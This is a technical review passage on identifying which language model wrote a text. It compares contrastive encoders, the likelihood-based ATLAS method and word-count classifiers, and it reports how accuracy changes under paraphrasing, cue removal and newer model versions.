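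The comparison doesn't show why LLM2vec did best. It was the largest and most recent of the five models, and Sun and colleagues trained it with LoRA but adjusted all the weights of the other four.

Sun and colleagues found that classifiers also improved with more training data, though the gain levelled off at about 10,000 samples. They kept the total number of training steps the same, so classifiers with less data went through their texts more often. The gain therefore came from the variety of the texts, not from longer training.

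### Contrastive training

A classification head has a fixed list of outputs, so adding a candidate model means retraining it. Contrastive training avoids this by teaching the encoder to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. The classifier then labels a new text according to the labelled texts closest to it.

The technique came from work on sentence meaning. *FAID* (2025) describes how SimCSE encodes a sentence twice, with different random noise in the network each time, and trains the encoder to place the two encodings close together. For attribution, researchers instead pair texts by the same author, regardless of topic.

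Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, trained an encoder in this way to detect machine-written text. They treated each language model as an author and assumed that models from the same company write more alike than models from different companies. They trained the encoder to represent a GPT-4 text, for example, as most similar to other GPT-4 texts, less similar to texts by other OpenAI models, even less similar to texts by other companies' models, and least similar to human writing.

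To turn this goal into a loss, the training program takes a text q and compares it with a group of texts that should be close, the positives, and a group that should be farther away, the negatives. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The loss is:

loss = −ln [ exp(P/τ) / (exp(P/τ) + Σ exp(Nᵢ/τ)) ]

P is the average similarity of q to the positives, the Nᵢ are its similarities to each negative, and τ is a small constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. Suppose τ is 0.1, P is 0.8, and there are two negatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. The loss is then 0.05, so the encoder needs little correction. If the first negative's similarity were 0.8 instead, equal to P, the loss would be 0.70, and the program would push that negative away from q. Guo and colleagues compute this loss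 separately for each step of the ordering and add the results. They also train a small head to separate human from machine text.

After training, they store the embeddings of all the training texts in a database. To label a new text, the classifier finds its nearest neighbours in the database and assigns their majority label. Ko and colleagues used the ten nearest neighbours when they adapted the method to attribution.

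Researchers can add texts from a new model to the database without retraining the encoder. Guo and colleagues tested this on detection by adding examples of texts unlike those in the training set. The average of recall on human texts and recall on machine texts rose by 7.0 points when the added texts covered new subjects, but only 0.8 points when they came from new models. An encoder trained on older models may not separate a new one well, and more examples in the database cannot correct that. *FAID* extends *DeTeCtive*'s approach to a third class, texts that people and language models wrote together.

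*OpenTuringBench* (2025), a benchmark for detection and attribution, comes with its own contrastive classifier. As Ko and colleagues describe it, the classifier uses a triplet loss, which compares three texts at a time:

loss = max(0, distance to a text by the same author − distance to a text by another author + 1)

The loss reaches zero only when the other author's text is farther away than the same author's text by at least 1. For each text, the training program picks the hardest examples in the batch, which are the farthest text by the same author and the nearest by another. The classifier then assigns a new text to the candidate with the nearest centroid, the average of that candidate's embeddings. This requires storing only one point per candidate, but it assumes that each candidate's texts form a single cluster. A vote among the new text's nearest neighbours also works if a model's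 news articles and product reviews form separate clusters.

Contrastive training does little to improve accuracy on texts like those in the training set. Ko and colleagues tested the two contrastive classifiers and Sun and colleagues' method on the same 7-billion-parameter encoder, with about 30,000 texts per family. All three identified the correct family out of five 99.5% to 99.6% of the time.

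### Likelihood methods

The classifiers described so far learn what separates the candidate models. Likelihood methods instead use a language model to estimate how probable a text is, because a text by Claude should be more probable under a good model of Claude's writing than under a good model of GPT's. Companies often withhold the probabilities from their own models, but an open model can serve as a proxy.

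Early versions used proxy models without training them further. They compute the surprisal of each token, −log P(token | earlier tokens), which is high for unexpected words. GPT-who, as Ko and colleagues describe it, computes surprisals under one model, summarizes how evenly they are spread through the text, and passes the summary to a logistic regression. Sniffer uses four proxy models and trains a small neural network on the differences between their surprisals. In Ko and colleagues' tests with five model families, Sniffer identified the correct family for 76.0% of texts and GPT-who for 58.6%, while the fine-tuned encoders exceeded 99%. Summary statistics from general-purpose proxies evidently miss much of what distinguishes the families.

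Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, which they published in October 2026, trains the proxy to imitate each family. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adds two small components for each family k. One is a prefix, a learned list of 3,584 numbers that the model processes before the text, like an extra first word. The other is a LoRA update with one shared part and one part specific to the family:

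W_k = W + B_k × A

All families share A, while each has its own B_k. With five families, the training program adjusts 24.8 million numbers, 0.33% of the model.

For a text by Claude, the program switches on Claude's prefix and B_k and adjusts them, along with A, to make the text more probable:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token t | earlier tokens, family k)

Here n is the number of tokens. The loss doesn't reward telling families apart, and the label only determines which components to train. Ko and colleagues chose this approach because a classifier that learns to predict labels can rely on any shortcut that separates the training texts. A model that learns to generate Claude's texts has to predict every token, so a single shortcut reduces its loss less.

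To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once for each family and records the probability of every token. The obvious next step would be to average the logarithms of these probabilities and pick the family with the highest average. One extreme token can decide such an average, so ATLAS compares the families token by token and limits how much each token can count. The score of family k on token t is:

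r(k, t) = product over every other family j of min( P_k / P_j , 1 )^(1/T)

P_k and P_j are the probabilities of the token under families k and j, and T is a constant. The "min" caps every ratio at 1, so a family's score is the same whether its probability is slightly or much higher than another family's. Suppose three families give a token probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and T is 1. The first family scores 1. The second scores 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, because its ratio to the third is capped at 1. The third scores (0.05/0.20) × (0.05/0.10) = 0.125.

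ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), then attributes the text to the family with the highest average. A rare name that is equally improbable under every family does not affect the result, because only the ratios between the families' probabilities matter.

Clipping can change which family wins, as an invented text of ten tokens shows. Family A makes nine of the tokens 1.5 times as probable as family B does, while B makes the remaining token 100 times as probable as A does. Without clipping, the nine tokens favor A by a factor of 1.5⁹ = 38, but the last favors B by 100, so B comes out 2.6 times as likely. With clipping and T = 1, A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.01 on the last, an average of 0.90. B scores 0.67 on nine tokens and 1 on the last, an average of 0.70. Averaged over all four values of T, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.85. The extreme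 token matters more as T increases, so A's lead shrinks from 0.20 at T = 1 to almost nothing at T = 8.

Clipping is useful because each set of components describes its family imperfectly. A hundredfold ratio may only mean that a word was common in one family's training texts, and a newer version of the other family may use it freely. If the components were perfect, clipping would throw away good evidence, because the unclipped ratio would be the best possible guide to the author.

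Ko and colleagues' tests support this explanation. Clipping raised accuracy by 4.6 points on texts from model versions newer than those in the training set, and by 5.1 points when the subjects were also new. It made little difference when the versions were the same as in training. Giving each family its own B_k instead of a shared one raised accuracy less, by 2.2 and 0.8 points. The 0.8 may be noise, since the full method's accuracy varied by up to half a point between training runs.

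### Choosing a classifier

The choice depends first on how many labelled texts are available. Ko and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same five families with different numbers of texts per family, and tested them on the same kinds of text:

| Classifier | 1,000 texts | 3,000 texts | 10,000 texts | About 30,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with classification head (Sun and colleagues) | 95.4% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
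| Nearest neighbours (*DeTeCtive*) | 96.3% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Nearest centroid (*OpenTuringBench*) | 48.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Likelihood (ATLAS) | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

With 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS did better than the other classifiers with 3,000. The nearest-centroid classifier needed about ten times as much data as the others to become competitive, but the comparison doesn't show whether its loss or its way of labelling texts was the cause. With 10,000 texts or more, the differences hardly matter on familiar material. Ko and colleagues designed both ATLAS and this benchmark, but they gave the other neural classifiers an encoder of the same size. On the news articles of *OpenTuringBench*, two of those classifiers beat ATLAS by less than a tenth of a point.

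Researchers who have no labelled texts can ask a general-purpose language model to name the author. If they have only a few long samples per candidate, Burrows' Delta is a reasonable start.

Computing power and access to model weights also limit the choice. Word counts need neither a graphics processor nor a language model. Fine-tuned encoders and ATLAS need an open model that researchers can modify, and Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on four high-end graphics processors. ATLAS also processes each text once per candidate family, so the computation grows with the number of families. Using a smaller open model can reduce it. With 10,000 texts per family, a version with half a billion parameters scored 98.3% on familiar material, compared with 99.6% for the full-size one, though the gap was wider on new subjects.

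Having the candidate models' weights helps less than one might expect, because the probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt, which an investigator usually doesn't know.

If someone has to justify the result, as in a plagiarism case, logistic regression on word counts is the easiest to defend because each phrase has a visible weight. Nearest-neighbour classifiers can show the training texts most similar to the disputed one, and the token scores in ATLAS show which words favoured which model family. A fine-tuned encoder with a classification head gives only probabilities. One compromise is to use a neural classifier for the decision and a word-count classifier to look for the reasons, although the two may rely on different cues.

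The choice of classifier also depends on how soon the candidate models will change. Word-count classifiers take little enough compute to retrain whenever a new model appears, and nearest-neighbour classifiers can take in new examples without retraining. For new versions of a known family, ATLAS was the most accurate method in Ko and colleagues' tests, at 84.3% against 72.0% for the next best. Adding an entirely new family is harder, and Ko and colleagues leave doing so without full retraining as an open problem.

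A study of self-recognition should compare the model under test with the most accurate classifier the researchers can train, even if a simpler one would be more convenient. A word-count classifier is also worth running, because if it succeeds too, the model could have recognized its own text from word frequencies alone.

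## Removing cues one by one to see what signal is left

Accuracy alone does not show which properties of a text a classifier uses to identify the model that wrote it, so researchers change one property in every text, such as the punctuation, and measure accuracy again. They interpret the drop in accuracy as that property's share of the signal.

The meaning of the drop in accuracy depends on whether researchers retrain the classifier. If they train a new one on the changed texts, its accuracy shows how much identifying information those texts still contain. If they test the old one on the changed texts, its accuracy may also fall because the texts differ from its training data, even when plenty of identifying information remains. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each change.

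The accuracy lost by removing each cue separately does not add up to the accuracy lost by removing them all, because cues overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier telling two models apart reaches 80% accuracy from formatting alone, 85% from word choice alone, and 90% from both. Removing the formatting lowers accuracy by 5 points and removing the word choice lowers it by 10, a total of 15. But removing both lowers it by 40 points, to the 50% expected from guessing. Either cue can supply the other 25 points on its own.

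Cues in real texts can overlap a lot. When Sun and colleagues gave a classifier only the formatting of the five assistants' answers, it was right 73.1% of the time. Yet removing all formatting and punctuation lowered accuracy only from 97.1% to 95.1%, because the words alone were enough to identify nearly all the same texts.

### Length and formatting

One way to weaken a cue is to ask the models to avoid it. Sun and colleagues did this by adding an instruction to every prompt for the four instruction-tuned models. Asking for at most one paragraph and 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text, with no bold or italic type, lists or other markup, lowered it to 91.4%. Each instruction roughly doubled the number of errors.

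An instruction meant to change one property of a text can change others too. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks ChatGPT for alternatives to Brie in a recipe, and it replies with a numbered list of five cheeses and a description of each. When also told to write in plain text, it names two cheeses in two sentences. Some of the drop that seems to come from removing formatting may therefore come from answers being shorter and having less content.

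Researchers avoid this problem by editing the finished text. For the formatting-only test, Sun and colleagues kept six elements (bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks) and replaced everything else with "xxx". They could also shorten the answers themselves instead of asking the models to write less. From the first token alone, accuracy was already around 50% for the assistants and the instruction-tuned models, since many assistants tend to open with a particular word. Accuracy rose with more text and levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

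### Scrambling and rewriting the words

The same study ran a series of tests on the words themselves. To test word order, Sun and colleagues stripped out punctuation and formatting and then shuffled the remaining words. They also tried shuffling the letters. In separate tests, they had another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase the original answers, translate them into Chinese, or summarize them in one paragraph. These are the accuracies:

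| Version of the text | Five assistants | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
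| Summarized | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

(For the original answers of the five assistants, the paper gives 97.8% beside its rewriting results and 97.1% everywhere else.)

After punctuation was removed, shuffling the words lowered the accuracy of the assistants' classifier by another 6.2 points. Word order may matter even less than this drop suggests, because the encoder was trained on ordinary sentences and may handle scrambled ones poorly. The words a model uses and how often it uses them are therefore enough to identify most answers. Letter frequencies help much less, since the models use letters at almost identical rates. The little accuracy that remains after shuffling letters may come partly from answer length.

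Identifying base models depends more on each cue. Removing punctuation and formatting lowered the classifier's score by 11.9 points for base models, compared with 2.0 for assistants, even though base models use little formatting. Their signal is weaker to begin with, so less of it is duplicated elsewhere in the text.

Accuracy stayed near 90% after translation into Chinese, which replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning, and after shuffling, which keeps every word but destroys much of the meaning. The classifier can therefore do without either cue as long as it has the other. Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrased and translated answers that meaning identifies a model better than exact words do, but their results don't show this.

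The summaries are better evidence that content plays a role, because a summary drops most of the original's wording and layout but keeps its main points. When the texts were replaced with one-paragraph summaries written by a different model, chance-corrected accuracy on the assistants fell from 0.96 to 0.48, so about half the signal remained.

### Removing several cues together

Paraphrasing may leave lists and headings in place, and removing formatting leaves the words, so a classifier always had something to fall back on in these tests. Modarres and colleagues applied both changes to the same texts. For their eight model families, they made the following versions of each answer:

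1. They cut words from both ends, 15 from each end if the answer was longer than 50 words.
2. They also removed formatting such as headings, list markers and bold type.
3. They also changed all letters to lower case and deleted punctuation, symbols and emojis.
4. Starting again from the raw answer, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences or the whole text.
5. They applied the first three steps to the paraphrases.

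For each version, they recomputed the same four types of evidence: layout, grammar, words and meaning (the embedding). The layout features include counts of headings, paragraphs, punctuation marks and repeated phrases. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Version | Layout | Grammar | Words | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
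| Ends removed | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Ends and formatting removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Ends, formatting, case and punctuation removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| One third paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| One third paraphrased, then stripped | 24.5% | 46.5% | 61.0% | 47.5% | 61.5% |
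| Fully paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Layout features lost the most signal, falling nearly three quarters on the chance-corrected scale, from 0.46 on the raw text to 0.12 after both changes. Word features fell about two fifths, from 0.77 to 0.47, but remained the strongest single type in every version. Paraphrasing alone hardly affected layout, because GPT-4o mini was instructed to keep the broad organization of paragraphs and lists and to stay within about 15% of the original length.

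The measured effect of each cue depends on the order in which researchers remove them. Stripping the surface of the text (its ends, formatting, case and punctuation) lowered the classifier's score by 14.4 points on the raw answers and 16.0 on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing lowered it by 9.6 points on the raw answers and 11.2 on the stripped ones. Together, the two changes lowered it by 25.5 points, slightly more than the 23.9-point sum of their separate effects on the raw answers, so surface and wording cues are slightly redundant.

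There was much less signal to begin with between closely related models. After both changes, accuracy on the six pairs of Llama models was between 54.7% and 59.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The same method had told the Mistral teacher and student apart more than 99% of the time before the changes, and it still did so 83.1% of the time afterward.

Modarres and colleagues also tested how much of the paraphrased and stripped text a classifier needs. They used only answers of at least 400 words so that they could compare the same answers at every length. Accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the full answer. The first token is very useful for classifying assistants' raw answers, but it no longer helps with these because the researchers had cut off the openings and reworded the rest.

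### The prompt-neutralized embedding

To see how far a text's subject masks its author in an embedding, Modarres and colleagues removed what all the answers to a prompt have in common:

neutralized embedding = embedding of the answer − average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt

A simplified example, with two models and one-number embeddings, shows why it helps to subtract each prompt's average embedding. On a prompt about baking, model A's answer has the value 5.2 and model B's has 4.8. On a prompt about tax, A's answer has 1.2 and B's has 0.8. No single cutoff separates A from B, because B's baking answer scores higher than A's tax answer. The averages for the two prompts are 5.0 and 1.0. Subtracting them leaves +0.2 for both of A's answers and −0.2 for both of B's, so a cutoff at 0 separates the models perfectly.

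In the experiment, neutralizing raised the accuracy of embeddings from 66.0% to 83.8% on raw text, and from 41.9% to 59.4% on text that had been both paraphrased and stripped. In seven of the eight versions it beat all four standard types of evidence combined. (The paper claims all eight, but word features were slightly better after the removal of the ends alone, at 76.3% against 76.1%.)

This method is still not usable for attribution because it requires every candidate's answer to the same prompt, which an investigator rarely has. It also assumes that the true author is among the models whose answers are averaged. Modarres and colleagues therefore treat it only as a diagnostic. The improvement shows that the embeddings already contained information about the author, but differences between subjects had hidden it from the classifier.

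### Why a paraphrase leaves part of the signal

GPT-4o mini was not told which model had written each text it rewrote, so whatever still identified the author after rewriting must have come from the original text.

Much of the signal that remained after paraphrasing was probably the choice and order of content. Modarres and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to keep every factual claim, name, number, example, qualification and conclusion. If one model usually gives three examples and ends with a warning, while another gives one example and ends with a recommendation, a faithful paraphrase keeps that difference. Sun and colleagues had language models describe the answers of ChatGPT and Claude. According to these descriptions, the answers differed in content as well as style, with ChatGPT giving more background and explanation and Claude keeping to the main points.

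In fiction, these choices are easier to separate from wording. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of stories by language models, starts with 304 features and counts a feature as style if a reader can judge it only from the texture of the prose, such as diction, rhythm or figurative language. Content and structure include what happens in the story, what causes it, whether the plot reaches closure, how the characters relate and the order in which the narrator presents events. After GPT-5.4 rated how far each feature depended on style, the researchers excluded 47, leaving 257. A paraphrase could change every sentence and leave most of those 257 unchanged.

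Some wording also survives paraphrasing. In Modarres and colleagues' tests, word features still identified the source of 68.2% of fully paraphrased texts, compared with 57.8% for embeddings. Names, numbers and technical terms have few substitutes, and many of them depend on which examples the model used. Word counts therefore also measure content, and no experiment here completely separates wording from content.

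### The rewriting model adds its own habits

A model that rewrites a text can add traces of itself, though it cannot add information about the original author. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Ship of Theseus* with texts by humans and six language models in seven genres, such as news, reviews and stories. They trained classifiers on half of the original texts and used four programs to paraphrase the other half up to three times.

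The best classifier, a fine-tuned encoder, had a macro-F1 of 0.77 on the original texts. One paraphrase by ChatGPT lowered this to 0.33, and two more lowered it only to 0.29. One paraphrase by Google's PaLM 2 lowered it to 0.44, and one by Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time, lowered it to 0.55. A classifier based on word counts started lower, at 0.61, but scored slightly higher than the encoder after ChatGPT's paraphrasing, at 0.35.

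When ChatGPT or PaLM 2 had rewritten a text, the encoder usually named that model as the author. On news articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased once, macro-F1 was 0.65 when Tripto and colleagues counted the rewriting model as the correct answer, compared with 0.26 when they counted the original author. Errors were spread more evenly over the candidates for texts rewritten by Pegasus or the paraphrasing program Dipper, neither of which was a candidate.

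The fall to 0.33 contrasts with the 91.4% that Sun and colleagues reported for paraphrased answers, and the main difference is the training data. A classifier trained only on original texts learns to associate ChatGPT's habits with ChatGPT, so it tends to misattribute texts that ChatGPT has paraphrased. If the same program paraphrased every training text, its habits appear in all of them and don't help distinguish the candidates, so the classifier learns to use the remaining differences. An investigator who suspects paraphrasing should therefore train on paraphrased texts, preferably from several programs, since the one actually used is unknown.

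The choice of rewriter may also affect the retrained classifiers' results. Sun et al. and Modarres et al. both used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the texts and had a GPT model among their candidates. A rewriter from another company, or one instructed to reorganize the content, might leave more or less of the signal.

### Editing human text leaves a different mark

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (August 2026), Shan, Lee and Hao compared text that models write from scratch with human text that models edit. They collected about 5,000 human texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and Reddit, and had eight open models generate about 40,000 texts of the same kinds. Three of the models also edited human texts, following 31 instructions, such as fixing the grammar or making the text more formal, at three target levels of change, which produced 273,420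 edited texts for analysis.

The researchers measured 14 simple features and trained logistic regressions on them. Human and generated texts were easy to separate, with 91.7% accuracy overall and between 79.5% and 99.1% for individual generators, compared with 50% for guessing. Two features were important under almost all conditions:

lexical diversity = number of different words / total number of words

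entropy = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are w. Entropy is high when a text uses many words about equally often. For example, a text of 256 different words, each used once, has an entropy of 8. Generated texts averaged about two standard deviations above human ones in diversity and one above in entropy.

Both features also depend on length, since longer texts repeat more words. Shan and colleagues therefore divided the texts into four groups by word count and trained a classifier on each. Accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 95.3%, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in every group, so differences in length do not explain the result.

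Editing did not push human texts towards the combination of high diversity and high entropy found in generated text. Effects here are the average change in a feature divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Diversity rose slightly (+0.24) and entropy fell (−0.28), though one editor, GPT-oss-120B, raised entropy (+0.44). The paper reports that editing changed lexical density, the share of words that carry content, more than any other feature (−3.10). However, its breakdowns by type of edit and by source give mostly small positive values, so this finding needs checking.

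With the 14 features, a classifier separated edited from generated text with an AUC of 0.98, but edited from human text with only 0.80. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one class above a random text from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) EditLens, a neural detector that takes the text itself as input, scored 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Editing leaves traces, but the simple counts miss many of them. Heavier editing was also easier to detect. EditLens recognized 46.8% of the texts in which at most a fifth of the words had changed, and 98.9% of those in which 60% to 80% had.

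Shan and colleagues tested whether a machine had been involved, not which one. Modarres and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the model's family, using prompts that asked the eight models either to write freely or to work from supplied material. For explanations, arguments and creative writing, the classifier named the right family 84.7% to 95.3% of the time. It was right only 35.9% of the time when the models rewrote a supplied passage, and 39.4% when they combined four supplied notes into one answer. In every case the classifier had trained on other sets of prompts, so unfamiliar prompts alone do not explain the drop.

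ChatGPT's rewriting was much easier to recognize in the 2023 experiments, probably because the other candidates wrote quite differently from ChatGPT. They included human writers and older models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. In Modarres and colleagues' test, eight modern assistants rewrote the same passages, and their versions shared most of their content.

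## Testing on subjects, languages and models the classifier has not seen

A test score predicts how a classifier will do on more texts like those in the test. In most experiments so far, the same model versions wrote the training and test texts, on the same kinds of subject and with the same settings, so the texts differed in little but the prompt. The difference is usually larger in real cases. An investigator may have to attribute a forum post with a classifier trained on news articles, or an answer from a model released after the classifier was trained. Researchers call a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it has to label a distribution shift.

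A classifier that scores almost perfectly on familiar texts may still do badly on new subjects, languages or models, because it may rely on cues that hold only in its training data. Suppose one version of a model begins nearly all its news articles with a place name and a date. A classifier trained on news could identify that model almost perfectly from the first line. The cue would be useless on product reviews, and it would disappear if the next version stopped opening articles this way.

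Tests on familiar texts can also hide differences in classifier quality. Ko and colleagues found that the fine-tuned encoders and ATLAS almost tied on familiar texts, but the classifiers were up to 14 points apart on texts from newer versions of the same model families.

### New prompts

The mildest shift is a new source of prompts for the same models. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving their four instruction-tuned models prompts from four collections. UltraChat is mostly synthetic, and Cosmopedia is meant for generating synthetic training data, while LmsysChat and WildChat come from real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers trained one classifier on the answers to each collection and tested every classifier on all four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

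| Tested on | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on LmsysChat | Trained on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 96.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Cosmopedia | 98.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| LmsysChat | 89.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| WildChat | 92.4% | 94.9% | 92.0% | 95.7% |

Each row uses the same test texts, so differences within a row come from the training data. The largest is 3.7 points, between the classifiers trained on WildChat and LmsysChat when both labelled WildChat answers. The differences between rows are larger. Every classifier did worst on LmsysChat and best on Cosmopedia, so some prompts produce answers that are harder to attribute.

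Comparing a classifier's score on its training dataset with its score on a new dataset can mislead. The classifier trained on UltraChat scored 98.9% on Cosmopedia, though it had seen no answers to Cosmopedia's prompts, and only 96.3% on UltraChat. To measure how much the shift hurt its performance, researchers need a second classifier trained on Cosmopedia's prompts. The second classifier scored 99.8% on Cosmopedia, so the shift lowered the first classifier's score by 0.9 points.

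In all four collections, the chatbot's task is to give an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about other tasks. Modarres and colleagues' classifier, which was also tested on unfamiliar prompts, did far worse when the models had to rewrite a supplied passage.

### New languages

The evidence on other languages comes from a different kind of classifier, a general-purpose language model, often called a judge, that names the author without being trained for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five judges texts by 34 models from 11 laboratories and asked which model had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. For one part of the study, the models wrote opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish, five in each language.

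Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct laboratory for 98.2% of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared with 99.1% in English. For the other eight laboratories, it was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 18.1% in English. Each language has only 65 texts from the three large laboratories, so the range across languages, from 96.9% to 100%, is a difference of two texts. It rarely named the exact model in any language, succeeding for 2.0% of texts overall and 5.2% in English.

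These results don't show that a classifier trained on English would work on other languages. A large language model was trained on text in those languages and may have learned separately how each laboratory's models write in Japanese or Polish. A classifier that counts English words would find almost none of them in either language. The translation experiment in the previous section doesn't settle the question, because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the Chinese versions. Its accuracy shows that the signal was still in the translations, but a classifier trained on the English originals might have missed it.

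### New settings and kinds of text

*OpenTuringBench* contains news articles by seven open models, along with tests that each change one condition. Ko and colleagues trained classifiers on the news articles and tested them on every condition. Guessing among the seven models would be right 14.3% of the time.

| What changed after training | Encoder with classification head | Nearest neighbours | ATLAS |
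|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 86.6% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Higher temperature | 70.2% | 84.4% | 89.7% |
| Each model rewrote its own articles | 79.5% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Models revised and continued human text | 28.6% | 27.5% | 41.9% |
| Essays instead of news | 41.1% | 56.6% | 95.7% |

Replacing the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama with versions of about 70 billion made little difference, although only two of the seven candidates changed. Raising the temperature hurt performance more, even though classifiers can barely tell one temperature from another. A likely explanation is that a classifier trained on low-temperature text comes to depend on phrases that each model often repeats. These phrases appear less often at a higher temperature, which weakens the evidence for every candidate.

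All the classifiers did poorly on text that mixed human and machine writing, and even ATLAS was right less than half the time. The methods differed most clearly on the essays, where ATLAS's score fell by four points and the next best classifier scored only 62.2%.

The encoder's score collapsed on essays but fell by less than five points on new subjects in Ko and colleagues' own benchmark. The training data probably explain much of the difference. *OpenTuringBench* supplies only news articles for training, so a classifier can learn cues that work on news but fail on essays. The other benchmark supplies four kinds of text, which favours cues that work on most of them. The two benchmarks also use different models and text lengths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

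### New versions of known models

That second benchmark, MAABench, came out with ATLAS in October 2026. It is the most direct test of what happens to a classifier as its candidates are updated. It covers five families with four versions each, and the classifiers train only on the oldest:

| Family | Training version | Later versions for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
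| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small, January 2025 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small of March 2026 |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout |

The 149,760 training texts are news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. For the test on new subjects, the model versions used in training wrote patent abstracts and forum questions. The training instructions listed detailed requirements for the output, while the instructions in this test were to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online question-and-answer community. Any drop in performance therefore reflects the new subjects and new instructions together. In the test on new versions, later models wrote the same four kinds of text as in training. The hardest test combined new subjects with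 new versions.

To rule out further shortcuts, Ko and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.7 and told it to write continuous prose without headings, lists or other formatting. The texts still differed in length despite the limits, with Claude's averaging 199 words and Mistral's 162.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | New subjects | New versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with classification head (Sun and colleagues) | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
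| Nearest neighbours (*DeTeCtive*) | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| Nearest centroid (*OpenTuringBench*) | 99.5% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-who | 58.6% | 55.3% | 41.7% | 39.9% |

On the chance-corrected scale, the encoder scores 0.99 on familiar texts, 0.65 on texts from new model versions, and 0.57 when the subjects are new as well. ATLAS scores nearly 1, 0.80 and 0.68 under the same conditions. The encoder mislabels about one in 230 familiar texts and more than one in four texts from newer versions.

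Every fine-tuned classifier was much less accurate on new model versions than on new subjects. With only one version of each family in the training data, a classifier cannot learn which habits belong to the family and which belong to that release. Releases in the same family can differ a great deal, as the two Mistral Small models did in Modarres and colleagues' comparison. ATLAS and the nearest-centroid classifier both became less accurate with each successive version. ATLAS remained more accurate on every version except the newest GPT model, where the two were within 1.5 points of each other.

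New subjects and new versions together lowered ATLAS's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. New subjects alone lowered it by 1.7 points and new versions alone by 15.4, which would leave 82.6%, but the actual score was 74.3%. For the encoder, adding the separate drops would give 67.5%, close to the actual 65.3%. ATLAS's lead over the encoder therefore shrinks from 12.3 points on new versions alone to 9.0 when the subjects are also new.

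More training text from the old versions brought only modest gains. Increasing it from 1,000 to about 30,000 texts per family raised the encoder's score on new versions from 60.0% to 71.0% and ATLAS's from 80.1% to 84.4%. ATLAS with 1,000 texts per family did better than any of the four fine-tuned encoders with about 30,000. The problem is probably smaller in practice than the benchmark suggests if a classifier's operators train it on several versions of each family and add new ones as they appear.

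#### Errors that favour one family

The errors on new versions were uneven. In the run that Ko and colleagues analysed in detail, ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the newer Gemini models' texts and 13.7% of the newer GPT models' texts to Claude. When the subjects were also new, these shares rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. In both cases, ATLAS correctly identified more than 92% of Claude's texts.

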